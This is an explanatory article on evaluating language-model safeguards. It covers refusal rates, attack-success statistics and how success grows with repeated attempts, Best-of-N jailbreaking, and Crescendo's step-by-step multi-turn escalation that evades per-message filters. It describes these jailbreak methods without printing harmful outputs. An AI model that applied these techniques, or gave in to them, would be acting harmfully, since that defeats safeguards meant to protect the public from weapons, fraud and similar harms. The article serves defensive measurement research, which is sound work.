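# Why refusal rates on fixed prompts overstate how well language models resist attack

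## What a refusal rate measures and what an attacker does

A refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a language model declines to answer. Developers and researchers often use it to report how well a model resists misuse, and they usually measure it by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests, once each, and counting the refusals. People who set out to misuse a model aren't limited to a fixed list or a single attempt, and their results can differ widely from those of a test. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a 70.4% success rate for human testers attacking CYGNET, a defended version of Llama 3 with a reported success rate of 0% under automated attacks. The two figures come from different set-ups, and Li and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

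Companies that offer language models have usage policies that forbid help with weapons, fraud, malware, harassment and much else, and they add safeguards to enforce those policies. A safeguard, or defense, is any measure meant to stop misuse. It may be extra training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), a filter on inputs or outputs, or a combination of these.

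### How a static test runs

The best-known test set of this kind is HarmBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it because earlier papers had each measured attacks in their own way. Li and colleagues took their requests from it, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as a standardized benchmark. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

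HarmBench contains 510 behaviors, each a harmful request that counts as the attacker's goal. Of these, 400 are text alone and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues summarized the usage policies of four AI companies, then drafted requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. They dropped or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. A hundred of the text behaviors are "contextual", meaning that the request refers to a passage of background text supplied with it. These are hard to satisfy with a search engine. One of the researchers tried to find answers on Google for 20 behaviors from each of several lists, and succeeded for half of those from AdvBench, an older list, and for none of the contextual ones.

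A run has three steps. First, each behavior becomes a test case, the exact input the model will receive. The model then writes a reply of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same reply every time. Finally, a judge decides whether the reply counts as a successful attack. A judge can be a person, a rule or another model. HarmBench uses a language model that its creators trained for the purpose, except for requests for copyrighted text, where a program checks whether the reply contains the protected passages. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of reply length alone could change the results of earlier scoring methods by up to 30%.

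The result is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of behaviors for which the judge counts the attack as a success. With *n* behaviors, and with J equal to 1 when the judge accepts reply *r* as a success on behavior *b* and to 0 when it does not,

ASR = (1/n) × [J(r₁, b₁) + J(r₂, b₂) + … + J(rₙ, bₙ)]

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading because the rate counts goals that attackers reached, not attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who fails 99 times on a behavior and succeeds once may score a full success on it, depending on how the researchers combine the attempts. The notation ASR@N makes the number of attempts explicit. It means the share of behaviors for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A test with one prompt and one reply per behavior gives ASR@1.

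HarmBench can run many attack methods on the same behaviors. The simplest, Direct Request, sends each behavior exactly as written in the benchmark. Another, Human Jailbreaks, inserts the behavior into templates that internet users had already shared. Both are static tests, meaning that the testers fix the prompts before they see the system they are testing. Several of HarmBench's 18 methods instead search for wording that works on the particular model, so a HarmBench score means little without the name of the attack that produced it.

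### Why the two rates do not add up to 100%

Many replies that are not refusals still fail to give the attacker what he or she wanted, so a refusal rate of 95% does not mean an attack success rate of 5%.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests. One attack translated each request into languages in which models have seen little text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a judge model had to rate the reply as specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

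Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had met the same problem when they tried to reproduce a translation attack on GPT-4 and got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their answer was a graded score. A judge model marks whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is

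score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so that a refusal gets 0 whatever else it contains, and a reply that is as specific as possible but not at all convincing gets 0.5. A partial answer lands somewhere in between, where a plain count of refusals would treat it as a complete failure of the safeguard.

HarmBench defines success differently. If a request asks for a malicious program and the model writes one that does not run, HarmBench counts a success, because the reply is a clear attempt to comply. This rule is meant to separate the strength of the safeguard from the model's skill at programming. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attacker gains, and for that purpose a broken program is worth less. Both choices are defensible, but they give different scores for the same replies, and neither score is simply one minus the refusal rate. HarmBench also does not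 count replies that only discuss the request, or harmful replies that answer a different request.

The opposite error also occurs. A model may apologize and then do what the user asked, and a rule that looks for apologies will record a refusal. Judges of every kind make mistakes, and some make more of them on one attack or model than on another.

The list can also include prompts that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had complied with between 31% and 52% of the unmodified prompts. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering harmless prompts lowers a model's refusal rate without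 making the model less safe.

### What the attacker brings

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model act against the user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, whereas prompt injections harm particular users, for instance by sending their private data to a stranger or deleting their files. Researchers test defenses against both with fixed lists of prompts, which leave out most of what an attacker can do.

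A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a multi-turn attack uses several turns. The attacker's budget is the attempts, turns, queries, computation, time or money available for the attack. An attack is adaptive if the attacker changes it in response to the defense or the model's replies.

A threat model specifies who attacks and with what goal, access, knowledge and budget. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access. Some can inspect the model's internal parameters, some can send queries and see the probabilities behind each reply, and some see only the text of the reply, as ordinary chat users do. Chouldechova and colleagues call for a more formal threat model that gives the exact criteria for success, the range of goals from which the test behaviors are sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

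A static test has a threat model as well, though its users seldom write it down. The attacker in it knows only prompts that already exist. He or she sends each of them once, pays no attention to the reply and moves on to the next request on the list. Real attackers depart from this in five ways:

- They make more attempts, sending a request again or rewording it after a refusal.
- They use more turns, so that a request the model would decline at the outset comes up in the middle of a conversation.
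- They bring human skill, and an experienced person can work out why the model declined and try something that is on no list.
- They search against the defense, often with software that produces many candidate prompts and uses the model's own replies to choose among them.
- They choose their target, since, as Li and colleagues observe, malicious users generally want a few harmful behaviors and have no need to succeed on all 240 in a test.

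### Average case and worst case

These differences amount to the difference between an average and a maximum. Let J(x) be 1 when the model's reply to prompt *x* counts as a successful attack, and 0 otherwise. A static test estimates the average of J(x) over some population of prompts. An attacker needs only one successful prompt, so security depends on the maximum of J(x) over all the prompts the attacker could find within the budget. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, the average is 0.001, but the maximum is 1 if the attacker can find that prompt.

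A larger static test does not close this gap. If a tester draws 400 prompts at random from a collection of known attacks and the model withstands them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.75% of the prompts in the collection would succeed. With 4,000 prompts, the bound would be ten times tighter. Either bound applies only to that collection, not to a prompt that somebody writes next week after studying the model. Researchers also usually select a test set's behaviors by hand, as in HarmBench, so even the claim about the collection assumes random sampling that the test may not have used.

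No one can check every prompt, either. In older research on image classifiers, attackers usually had to keep their changes to a picture small, which limited the search. Mazeika and colleagues note that attacks on language models have no such limit and can use any input. Their results also show how much an average can conceal. None of the 33 models held up against every attack in the set, and each attack did badly against at least one model. They also trained a model against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently from GCG.

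How strong an attacker to assume is a matter of judgment. Nasr and colleagues take the strict view that is standard in computer security: the attacker knows how the defense works and has ample computing power, and a defense that can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of processors is not secure. This standard establishes whether a defense can fail but not how much effort the attack takes, which may matter more to a company that wants to deter casual misuse and can limit how often each customer sends queries. Li and colleagues gave each tester at most 30 minutes per behavior, and they note that real attackers could take longer or use more people. A worst-case claim should therefore state how much time, labor and computing power the attacker is assumed to have, and failure to find an attack is poor evidence of security if the search was weak. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point about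 filters and other measures outside the model. Attacks on these have to suit the particular defense, and without such attacks it is hard to tell whether a defense is robust or has not been tested properly.

### What static tests are good for

Static tests are still useful, partly because they are very cheap. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on their whole set of 313 prompts, and score the replies, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. If a human tester spent the full half hour on each of the 240 behaviors that Li and colleagues used, the work would take 120 hours, before anyone checked the results. A developer who changes a model every few days can run the static test after each change as a regression check, to see whether the change has broken something that used to work. If the new version answers harmful requests that the old one declined, the developer knows something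 went wrong without needing a theory of how attackers behave.

Refusal rates on fixed prompts are also useful for comparing versions of a model, or different models, provided that the behaviors, reply length, sampling settings and judge stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, which made the published figures almost impossible to compare. The comparison also loses its value if a developer has trained the model on the list, so HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for the final test, and forbids researchers to tune an attack or a defense on the test behaviors. Nasr and colleagues observe a related weakness in fixed sets of old jailbreak prompts. These prompts worked on some earlier model when they were published, and a newer model may refuse them only because they are familiar.

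Finally, a static test measures fairly directly how a model treats ordinary users who ask for something harmful in plain words. Many of these users will not try to get around a refusal. For them, the refusal rate is close to the quantity of interest, as long as the test prompts resemble what they type. But refusing direct requests is an easy standard to meet. Mazeika and colleagues found that several models, including Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, refused direct requests for egregious behavior even though their makers had taken no specific safety measures in training.

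## How repeated attempts raise the success rate

A user who gets a refusal can send the request again. Chat models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, which HarmBench uses, the model always chooses the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it chooses unlikely tokens more often. An attacker can also change the wording slightly on each attempt.

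### From ASR@1 to ASR@N

Suppose that every attempt at a behavior succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, the chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. ASR@N is the average of this quantity over the K behaviors in the test set:

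ASR@N = (1/K) × [(1 − (1 − p₁)^N) + (1 − (1 − p₂)^N) + … + (1 − (1 − p_K)^N)]

For N = 1, the formula reduces to the average of the p's. For larger N, the result also depends on how p varies between behaviors. For example, three models could all have an ASR@1 of 2% but different distributions of p. In the first, every behavior has p = 2%. In the second, p is 100% for 2% of the behaviors and 0% for the rest. In the third, p follows a Beta(0.2, 9.8) distribution. A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, α and β, set its shape and its mean, α/(α + β), which is 2% here. About two-thirds of the third model's behaviors have a p below 1%, and a few have a much higher one.

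| Attempts per behavior | p = 2% for every behavior | 2% always succeed, 98% never | p follows Beta(0.2, 9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2% | 61% |

ASR@1 alone therefore isn't enough to predict ASR@N, but it does limit the range of possible values. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given behavior, climbs steeply for small p and then flattens, so spreading the same average unevenly over the behaviors lowers ASR@N. If a model has an ASR@1 of 2%, its ASR@100 can range from 2%, when every attempt succeeds on 2% of behaviors and none succeeds on the rest, to 87%, when each attempt has a 2% chance on every behavior.

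The spread of p matters so much because after N attempts, behaviors with a p well above 1/N have almost certainly succeeded, while those with a p well below it probably haven't. A few easy behaviors can account for nearly all of the average p, while the hard ones determine how much the success rate rises with more attempts. If 2% of behaviors always succeed and the other 98% have a p of one in a thousand, ASR@1 is 2.1%, almost the same as in the all-or-nothing model, but ASR@1000 is 64%.

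Real defenses can differ in this way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench behaviors on Gemma-2-9B, an open model, under two defenses. One was SAGE, which instructs the model to assess each request before answering it, and the other was a separate classifier that blocks requests it considers harmful. The attempts failed 99.8% of the time against SAGE and 95.6% of the time against the classifier, and the single-attempt success rates differed by a factor of nearly twenty. Yet at least one attempt succeeded for 12 behaviors under SAGE and 10 under the classifier, a gap too small to rank the defenses. If all behaviors had been equally hard, at least one attempt would have succeeded for about 21 behaviors under SAGE and about 99 under the classifier.

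A tester who has stored M attempts per behavior can calculate ASR@N for any N up to M without assuming anything about the spread. If *k* of the M attempts succeeded, a random selection of N of them contains at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Two successes in 100 attempts, for example, give a 19% chance of success within 10. Zhang and colleagues use this formula for their results. It can't go beyond M, so estimating what 1,000 attempts would do from a record of 100 takes some assumption about how p varies.

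### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The claim that success grows predictably with the number of attempts goes back to Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to the surface of a request, such as its spelling and capital letters, and sends one version after another until the model complies. It uses nothing but the model's replies. Because the attack needs many samples, they wanted to forecast its results from shorter runs, and they found that the measured rates lay close to the curve

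−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as 1 − ASR, the share of behaviors that have not yet succeeded. The curve then means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies this share by the same factor, 10^(−b). Statisticians call such a relationship a power law.

The curve fitted well for many models and several kinds of input, and Hughes and colleagues could use it to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. For some models, including GPT-4o, the success rate rose slightly faster than the curve predicted. Hughes and colleagues thought that longer runs and a judge with fewer false positives would test the curve better, since false positives add up over many attempts. However, the curve is only a fit to the data, so it does not explain why *b* differs between models.

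### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The spread of p may explain this. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution across the behaviors and base a forecasting method on this assumption.

1. They make *n* attempts at each behavior, typically 100, and count the successes. Each attempt runs the whole process again: the attack produces a prompt, the model replies and the judge scores the reply.
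2. They find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. If p follows a Beta distribution, the counts follow a related one, the Beta-Binomial, which allows for the luck in a small sample. A behavior with no success in 100 attempts need not have a p of zero. With p = 1%, that outcome has a probability of 37%.
3. They extrapolate from the measured ASR@n to a larger N.

The extrapolation rests on an exact result. Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives

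1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so a forecast that starts from the measured rate needs only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For the imaginary model with α = 0.2 and an ASR@100 of 39%, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 61%, within a point of the exact value. The parameter α plays the part of *b* in the earlier curve. It depends on how many behaviors have a p close to zero: the more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the remaining behaviors give way. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their formula implies the reverse.)

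To check the forecasts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench behaviors in each of twelve set-ups, which combined three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They then predicted ASR@1000 from a random sample of 100 attempts per behavior. The Beta forecast was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each behavior's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points on average because it treats any behavior with no successes in the sample as impossible to elicit. In one set-up, the true ASR@1000 was 88.0%, the Beta forecast was 88.9% and the simpler method's was 65.4%.

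The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a target ASR. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it predicted that reaching an ASR of 95% would take 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. Testers planning such a measurement do better to test more behaviors than to make more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α varied least with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 behaviors.

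Ranking models by ASR@1 can be misleading, even within the same data. With random text changes and HarmBench's own judge, the fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks about three times as resistant. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. With the other judge, Llama's early advantage in resistance shrank to less than one percentage point. The ranking of attacks can also change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from a model trained to write attack text did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes were doing better by the fifteenth.

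The average error of 1.66 points is small, but the method assumes a Beta distribution, which does not always fit the data. It passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve set-ups. In the other three the fit was doubtful or poor, and one of these had the largest error, a forecast six points too low. A Beta distribution also gives no behavior a p of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% with enough attempts. If a filter makes some requests impossible, the real curve will level off below that. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula that includes a share of unbreakable behaviors, but it is hard to tell from 100 failed attempts whether p is zero or one in 10,000. They also left out the most expensive frontier models because of the cost, so the method's accuracy on those is unknown.

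*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. It assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across behaviors, which gives fewer extremely hard behaviors than a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly as N grows, and the share of behaviors not yet elicited shrinks faster than any fixed power of N. If this is right, the Beta method should tend to underestimate the success rate at very large N. The errors that Feng and colleagues report do tend in that direction, although they could have other causes.

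Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test sets. In a list of a few hundred behaviors, one is the hardest to elicit. When only that one is left, the chance that all N attempts at it fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially with N.

Biroli tested the theory on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and reports that fits to at most 100 altered versions of each prompt predicted the results for 10,000. Most of these experiments altered the prompts by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which customers of a commercial service can't do. A smaller check that changed characters in the prompts supported the same structure.

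The fitted values again show why the average is a poor guide. For the median prompt, p was about 6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5% for Gemma-2-9B. For a prompt two standard deviations harder than the median, p was far lower for Llama, at about one in 700, than for Gemma, at about one in 80. Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each model, so these figures can't be used to judge which model is safer.

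### Sending the same prompt many times

Attackers can get much of this effect without changing the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which an attack that varied only the decoding settings (the temperature and similar rules for choosing tokens) had an attack success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG. The decoding attack had 392 replies per behavior to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 attempts, even a behavior with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

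To test whether the settings themselves made a difference, the researchers collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 original settings and at two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single reply (ASR@1) stayed near 0.2 under all settings except the hottest, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

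As the temperature went up, p fell for many prompts but rose slightly for others that had been at practically zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not over 49 attempts, because a prompt whose p rises from 0 to 2% goes from no chance of success to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The gain therefore came from combining random decoding with many attempts. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where ASR@1 rose more noticeably with the temperature.

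Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 prompts they had checked for harmfulness to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The attack success rate was 0.83. The prompts came from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which the best reached 0.88 on the same model with about 50 attempts and most stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the more elaborate jailbreaks added much beyond plain repetition.

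These two experiments used different models and different prompts, so their results can't be read together as a rise from 0.2 to 0.83. Because many of the 160 prompts ask for little or nothing harmful, 0.83 overstates how often repetition extracts something dangerous, but it is still a fair baseline for jailbreaks tested on the same list.

### When attempts are not really different

The formula for ASR@N assumes that attempts are independent. If an attacker sends an identical prompt to a model at temperature 0, and nothing else in the system varies, all 100 attempts produce the same response, so ASR@100 equals ASR@1. Attempts can differ because the prompt changes, the model samples different tokens, or the defense behaves differently.

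An attacker who both alters the prompt and asks for several replies to each version makes attempts that are only partly independent. Biroli gives each version *a* of behavior *b* its own success probability p(b, a), so that with N versions and M replies to each

ASR@(N, M) = average over b of { 1 − [average over a of (1 − p(b, a))^M]^N }

Ten replies to one version of a prompt give an attacker no better chance of success than one reply to each of ten versions, and usually a worse one, because a poor version makes all ten attempts likely to fail. A report of "1,000 attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless it states how many different prompts the tester sent.

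A defense can also add randomness. SAGE has the model judge a request and answer it in the same reply, so each attempt samples the judgment again. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 and repeating their 100 attempts per behavior with a fixed prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of behaviors with at least one success fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without a defense. With SelfDefend, which has a separate model make the judgment at temperature 0, it fell from 21 to 13. Some of the attacks on SAGE therefore succeeded because repeated attempts resampled the safety judgment. The difference between these drops was clear on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the uncertainty was too large to establish it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

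A classifier that screens prompts normally gives an identical prompt the same verdict every time. On Llama-3.1-8B behind such a classifier, repeating a fixed prompt 100 times succeeded for 13 of 100 behaviors, while trying 100 differently worded prompts of the same type succeeded for 57. Under SAGE the figures were 67 and 74, a difference within the margin of error. Many of these successes were weak. Under a stricter standard that required operationally useful detail, the count of 67 fell to 24.

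Testers can easily overlook a lack of variation. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks produced a single fixed prompt per behavior, while the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The stored replies still differed in places because the server processed requests in batches, which introduced tiny numerical differences. Every reply was genuine, and reading them revealed nothing wrong. After finding the mistake, they set the temperature to 1.0 and reran all the experiments.

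They recommend checking any Best-of-N result by counting the distinct replies among the N attempts for each behavior, dividing by N, and taking the median over the behaviors. A value near 1 means that almost every attempt produced a different reply, and a value of 1/N means that every attempt produced the same reply. In their main experiments the value was between 0.97 and 1.00.

A low value is a reason to check for a mistake but doesn't prove there is one, since a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock message also produces identical replies. The attempts may not be independent even when the value is high, because a model can phrase the same refusal in many ways.

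## How attacks escalate over a conversation

In the experiments on repeated attempts, each attempt began with an empty conversation, so nothing the model wrote on one attempt could affect the next. In a multi-turn attack, earlier messages and replies stay in the model's context (the text it uses to write its next reply), so the attacker can build on them.

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They first tested it by hand on seven chat services and open models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama. They tried ten tasks on each, with at most four attempts per task, and failed on one of the 70 combinations of model and task. Some tasks were mild, such as writing a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. Others asked for extremist propaganda or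 instructions for making drugs.

### The procedure

Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 plays the attacker. The attacker model receives a description of the method and examples of successful attacks. A run then goes as follows:

1. The attacker model writes a message. The first one is a harmless question about a subject related to the goal. Each later message picks up something from the target model's last reply and moves a little closer to the goal.
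2. The target model replies, with the whole conversation so far in its context.
3. A judge model checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the message from the target's conversation, and the attacker model tries a different one. The attacker model keeps a record of the refusal, but the target doesn't. The program can step back like this up to ten times.
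4. If the target answered, a judge model scores how fully the reply achieves the goal, from 0 to 100. The attacker model sees the score and a summary of the reply before it writes the next message.
5. The run ends when the judge counts a success or when the conversation reaches its limit, normally ten rounds.

A second judge checks the first one's reasoning. The researchers added it because the first judge, also GPT-4, sometimes found that a reply completed the task but did not count it as a success, on the grounds that the content broke safety rules.

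A single run of Crescendo can contain several retries, because the attack can step back after a refusal. When Crescendomation was not allowed to step back, it still always produced a political misinformation article on GPT-4, but it struggled to produce an extremist manifesto. Allowing 20 rounds instead of ten made up for only part of the loss.

### The 2024 results

The main comparison used 50 requests from AdvBench and ten independent runs per request. On GPT-4, 56.2% of Crescendo's runs succeeded, and 49 of the 50 requests had at least one successful run. On Gemini Pro, 82.6% of the runs succeeded, and every request had at least one successful run.

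Russinovich and colleagues compared these figures with four other automated attacks. PAIR has a model rewrite a single prompt based on the target's replies. Many-shot jailbreaking places about a hundred invented examples of harmful answers before the request. The Contextual Interaction Attack writes a series of preliminary questions in advance, and Chain of Attack refines a multi-turn conversation automatically. The four attacks had average success rates between 22.0% and 40.0% on GPT-4 and between 24.0% and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 as "29-61%", which is the difference in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate; the difference itself was 16 to 34 percentage points.

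The gap between Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking was smaller when one success in ten runs was enough. On GPT-4, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 37.0% of its runs but succeeded at least once on 43 of the 50 requests. On 100 HarmBench behaviors, Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of runs on average and many-shot jailbreaking in 38.9%, but they succeeded at least once in ten runs on 91% and 70% of the behaviors.

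GPT-4 served as attacker and judge throughout, and in many of these tests as the target too, so any consistent errors in its judging would affect the results. The researchers read the highest-scoring replies themselves to catch any that GPT-4 had wrongly scored as successes. Most tasks took fewer than five turns on average.

### The same method on newer models

Later researchers have mostly used Crescendo as a baseline for their own attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran it with its original settings and up to 50 messages per behavior. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) ran it on four open models and counted a success when a judge scored the reply at least 4 out of 5 for harm, which corresponds to nearly complete instructions. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates for one attempt and for ten. All three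 papers took their behaviors from HarmBench.

| Target model | Behaviors | Crescendo's success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 159 | 74.2% | Zhang, Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 159 | 24.1% | Zhang, Wei and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 56% | Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 159 | 34.0% in one attempt, 74.2% in ten | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 159 | 3.1% in one attempt, 18.2% in ten | Song and colleagues |
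| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 10.7% in one attempt, 40.9% in ten | Song and colleagues |

The studies differ in their judges and budgets, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly. In *MT-JailBench*, GPT-5 resisted Crescendo, the 2024 method, much better than GPT-4o did. But with ten attempts, Crescendo still succeeded on two-fifths of the behaviors on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

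The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini may understate how well a real attacker would do. Song and colleagues label the results on these two models as transfer attacks, meaning attacks prepared on one model and used on another. If the label applies to Crescendo as well as to their own method, Crescendo's messages could not build on what the target had just written, and a live attack that did so might do better.

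Two smaller results are in a similar range. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) reports Crescendo success rates from 16.7% on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to 50.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it used only 12 tasks, so 16.7% is two successes. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found rates of 56% to 78% on the four open models for a harm score of 4 or more, but only 8% to 24% for the maximum score of 5. Crescendo often obtained most of an answer but not all of it.

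Smaller open models remain easy to attack. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo conversations with four open models, each with at most eight turns and two backtracks. A single judge model rated 69.6% of the conversations successful, and those took 3.3 turns on average. The researchers did not test how much the success rate depended on the judge.

### Why checks on single messages miss it

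Many safeguards assess one message at a time. A filter may score each user message for signs of a policy violation, and safety training often consists of harmful requests paired with refusals. Both work best when the message makes the harmful aim clear. In a Crescendo attack, the attacker may never state that aim. The last message may only ask the model to expand on an item in its previous reply, a request that seems largely harmless out of context.

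Refusing is also harder to justify late in a conversation, because the model has already discussed the subject at length and the final request asks for only a small extension of what it has written. A filter on the model's outputs has a better chance of stopping the attack, because the finished answer contains the harmful material whatever the earlier turns were. Google's Gemini service blocked the finished answer in two of the 69 manual successes that Russinovich and colleagues counted. They also note that some content, such as misinformation, is hard for any filter to recognize.

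Ozmen and Majumdar tried to measure how early a safeguard could tell that an attack was going to work. They gave Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, the first four turns of conversations that had lasted at least six. When they compared its scores for successful and failed attacks, it ranked the successful one higher only 49% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Their own classifier, which follows how the wording of the conversation shifts from message to message, managed 61% with two turns and 70% with six. (An earlier version scored 99%, almost entirely because failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit and successful ones stopped sooner.)

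This is weaker evidence against Llama Guard than it looks. Both groups of conversations were attacks, so a filter that flagged every conversation with equal confidence would also have scored 50%. The researchers would have needed harmless conversations on similar subjects to test whether a filter detects escalation.

Each message in a Crescendo attack depends on the model's previous reply, but a fixed list of conversations can't react to the model under test. Russinovich and colleagues took the attacker's messages from successful runs on other models and replayed them unchanged on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The messages still worked for most tasks, but less often than an attack tailored to the target, and for a few tasks the success rate fell to nearly zero. A fixed multi-turn test therefore probably understates what a live attacker can do.

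### How the earlier turns change the outcome

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of context on Llama 2 70B with a three-message conversation that ends in a paragraph containing a swear word. The model usually begins refusals with "I" and agreements with "Sure", so they estimated how likely it was to comply from the probabilities of these two words.

In this conversation, the model was much more likely to comply when the earlier turns were included and when the user's request left out the explicit term. The second message had a 36.2% chance of compliance on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first message and its reply. The third message had a 17.3% chance after the second alone and a 99.9% chance after both earlier messages. The chance fell below 1% when the third message named the explicit term instead of referring back to the model's reply.

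In one experiment, researchers fed a model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except where a sentence reminded the model that a word in the task was controversial. The chance still rose to 100% when the most influential sentence was removed, which suggests that the accumulated text mattered more than any single sentence. This evidence comes from one mild task on one model, and compliance was estimated from the first word of the reply, which is only a rough guide to the rest.

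In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens inside the model. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version protected by circuit breakers, a defense that retrains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text no longer lead to a coherent answer. A representation is the list of numbers, 4,096 in this model, that a layer computes for each token.

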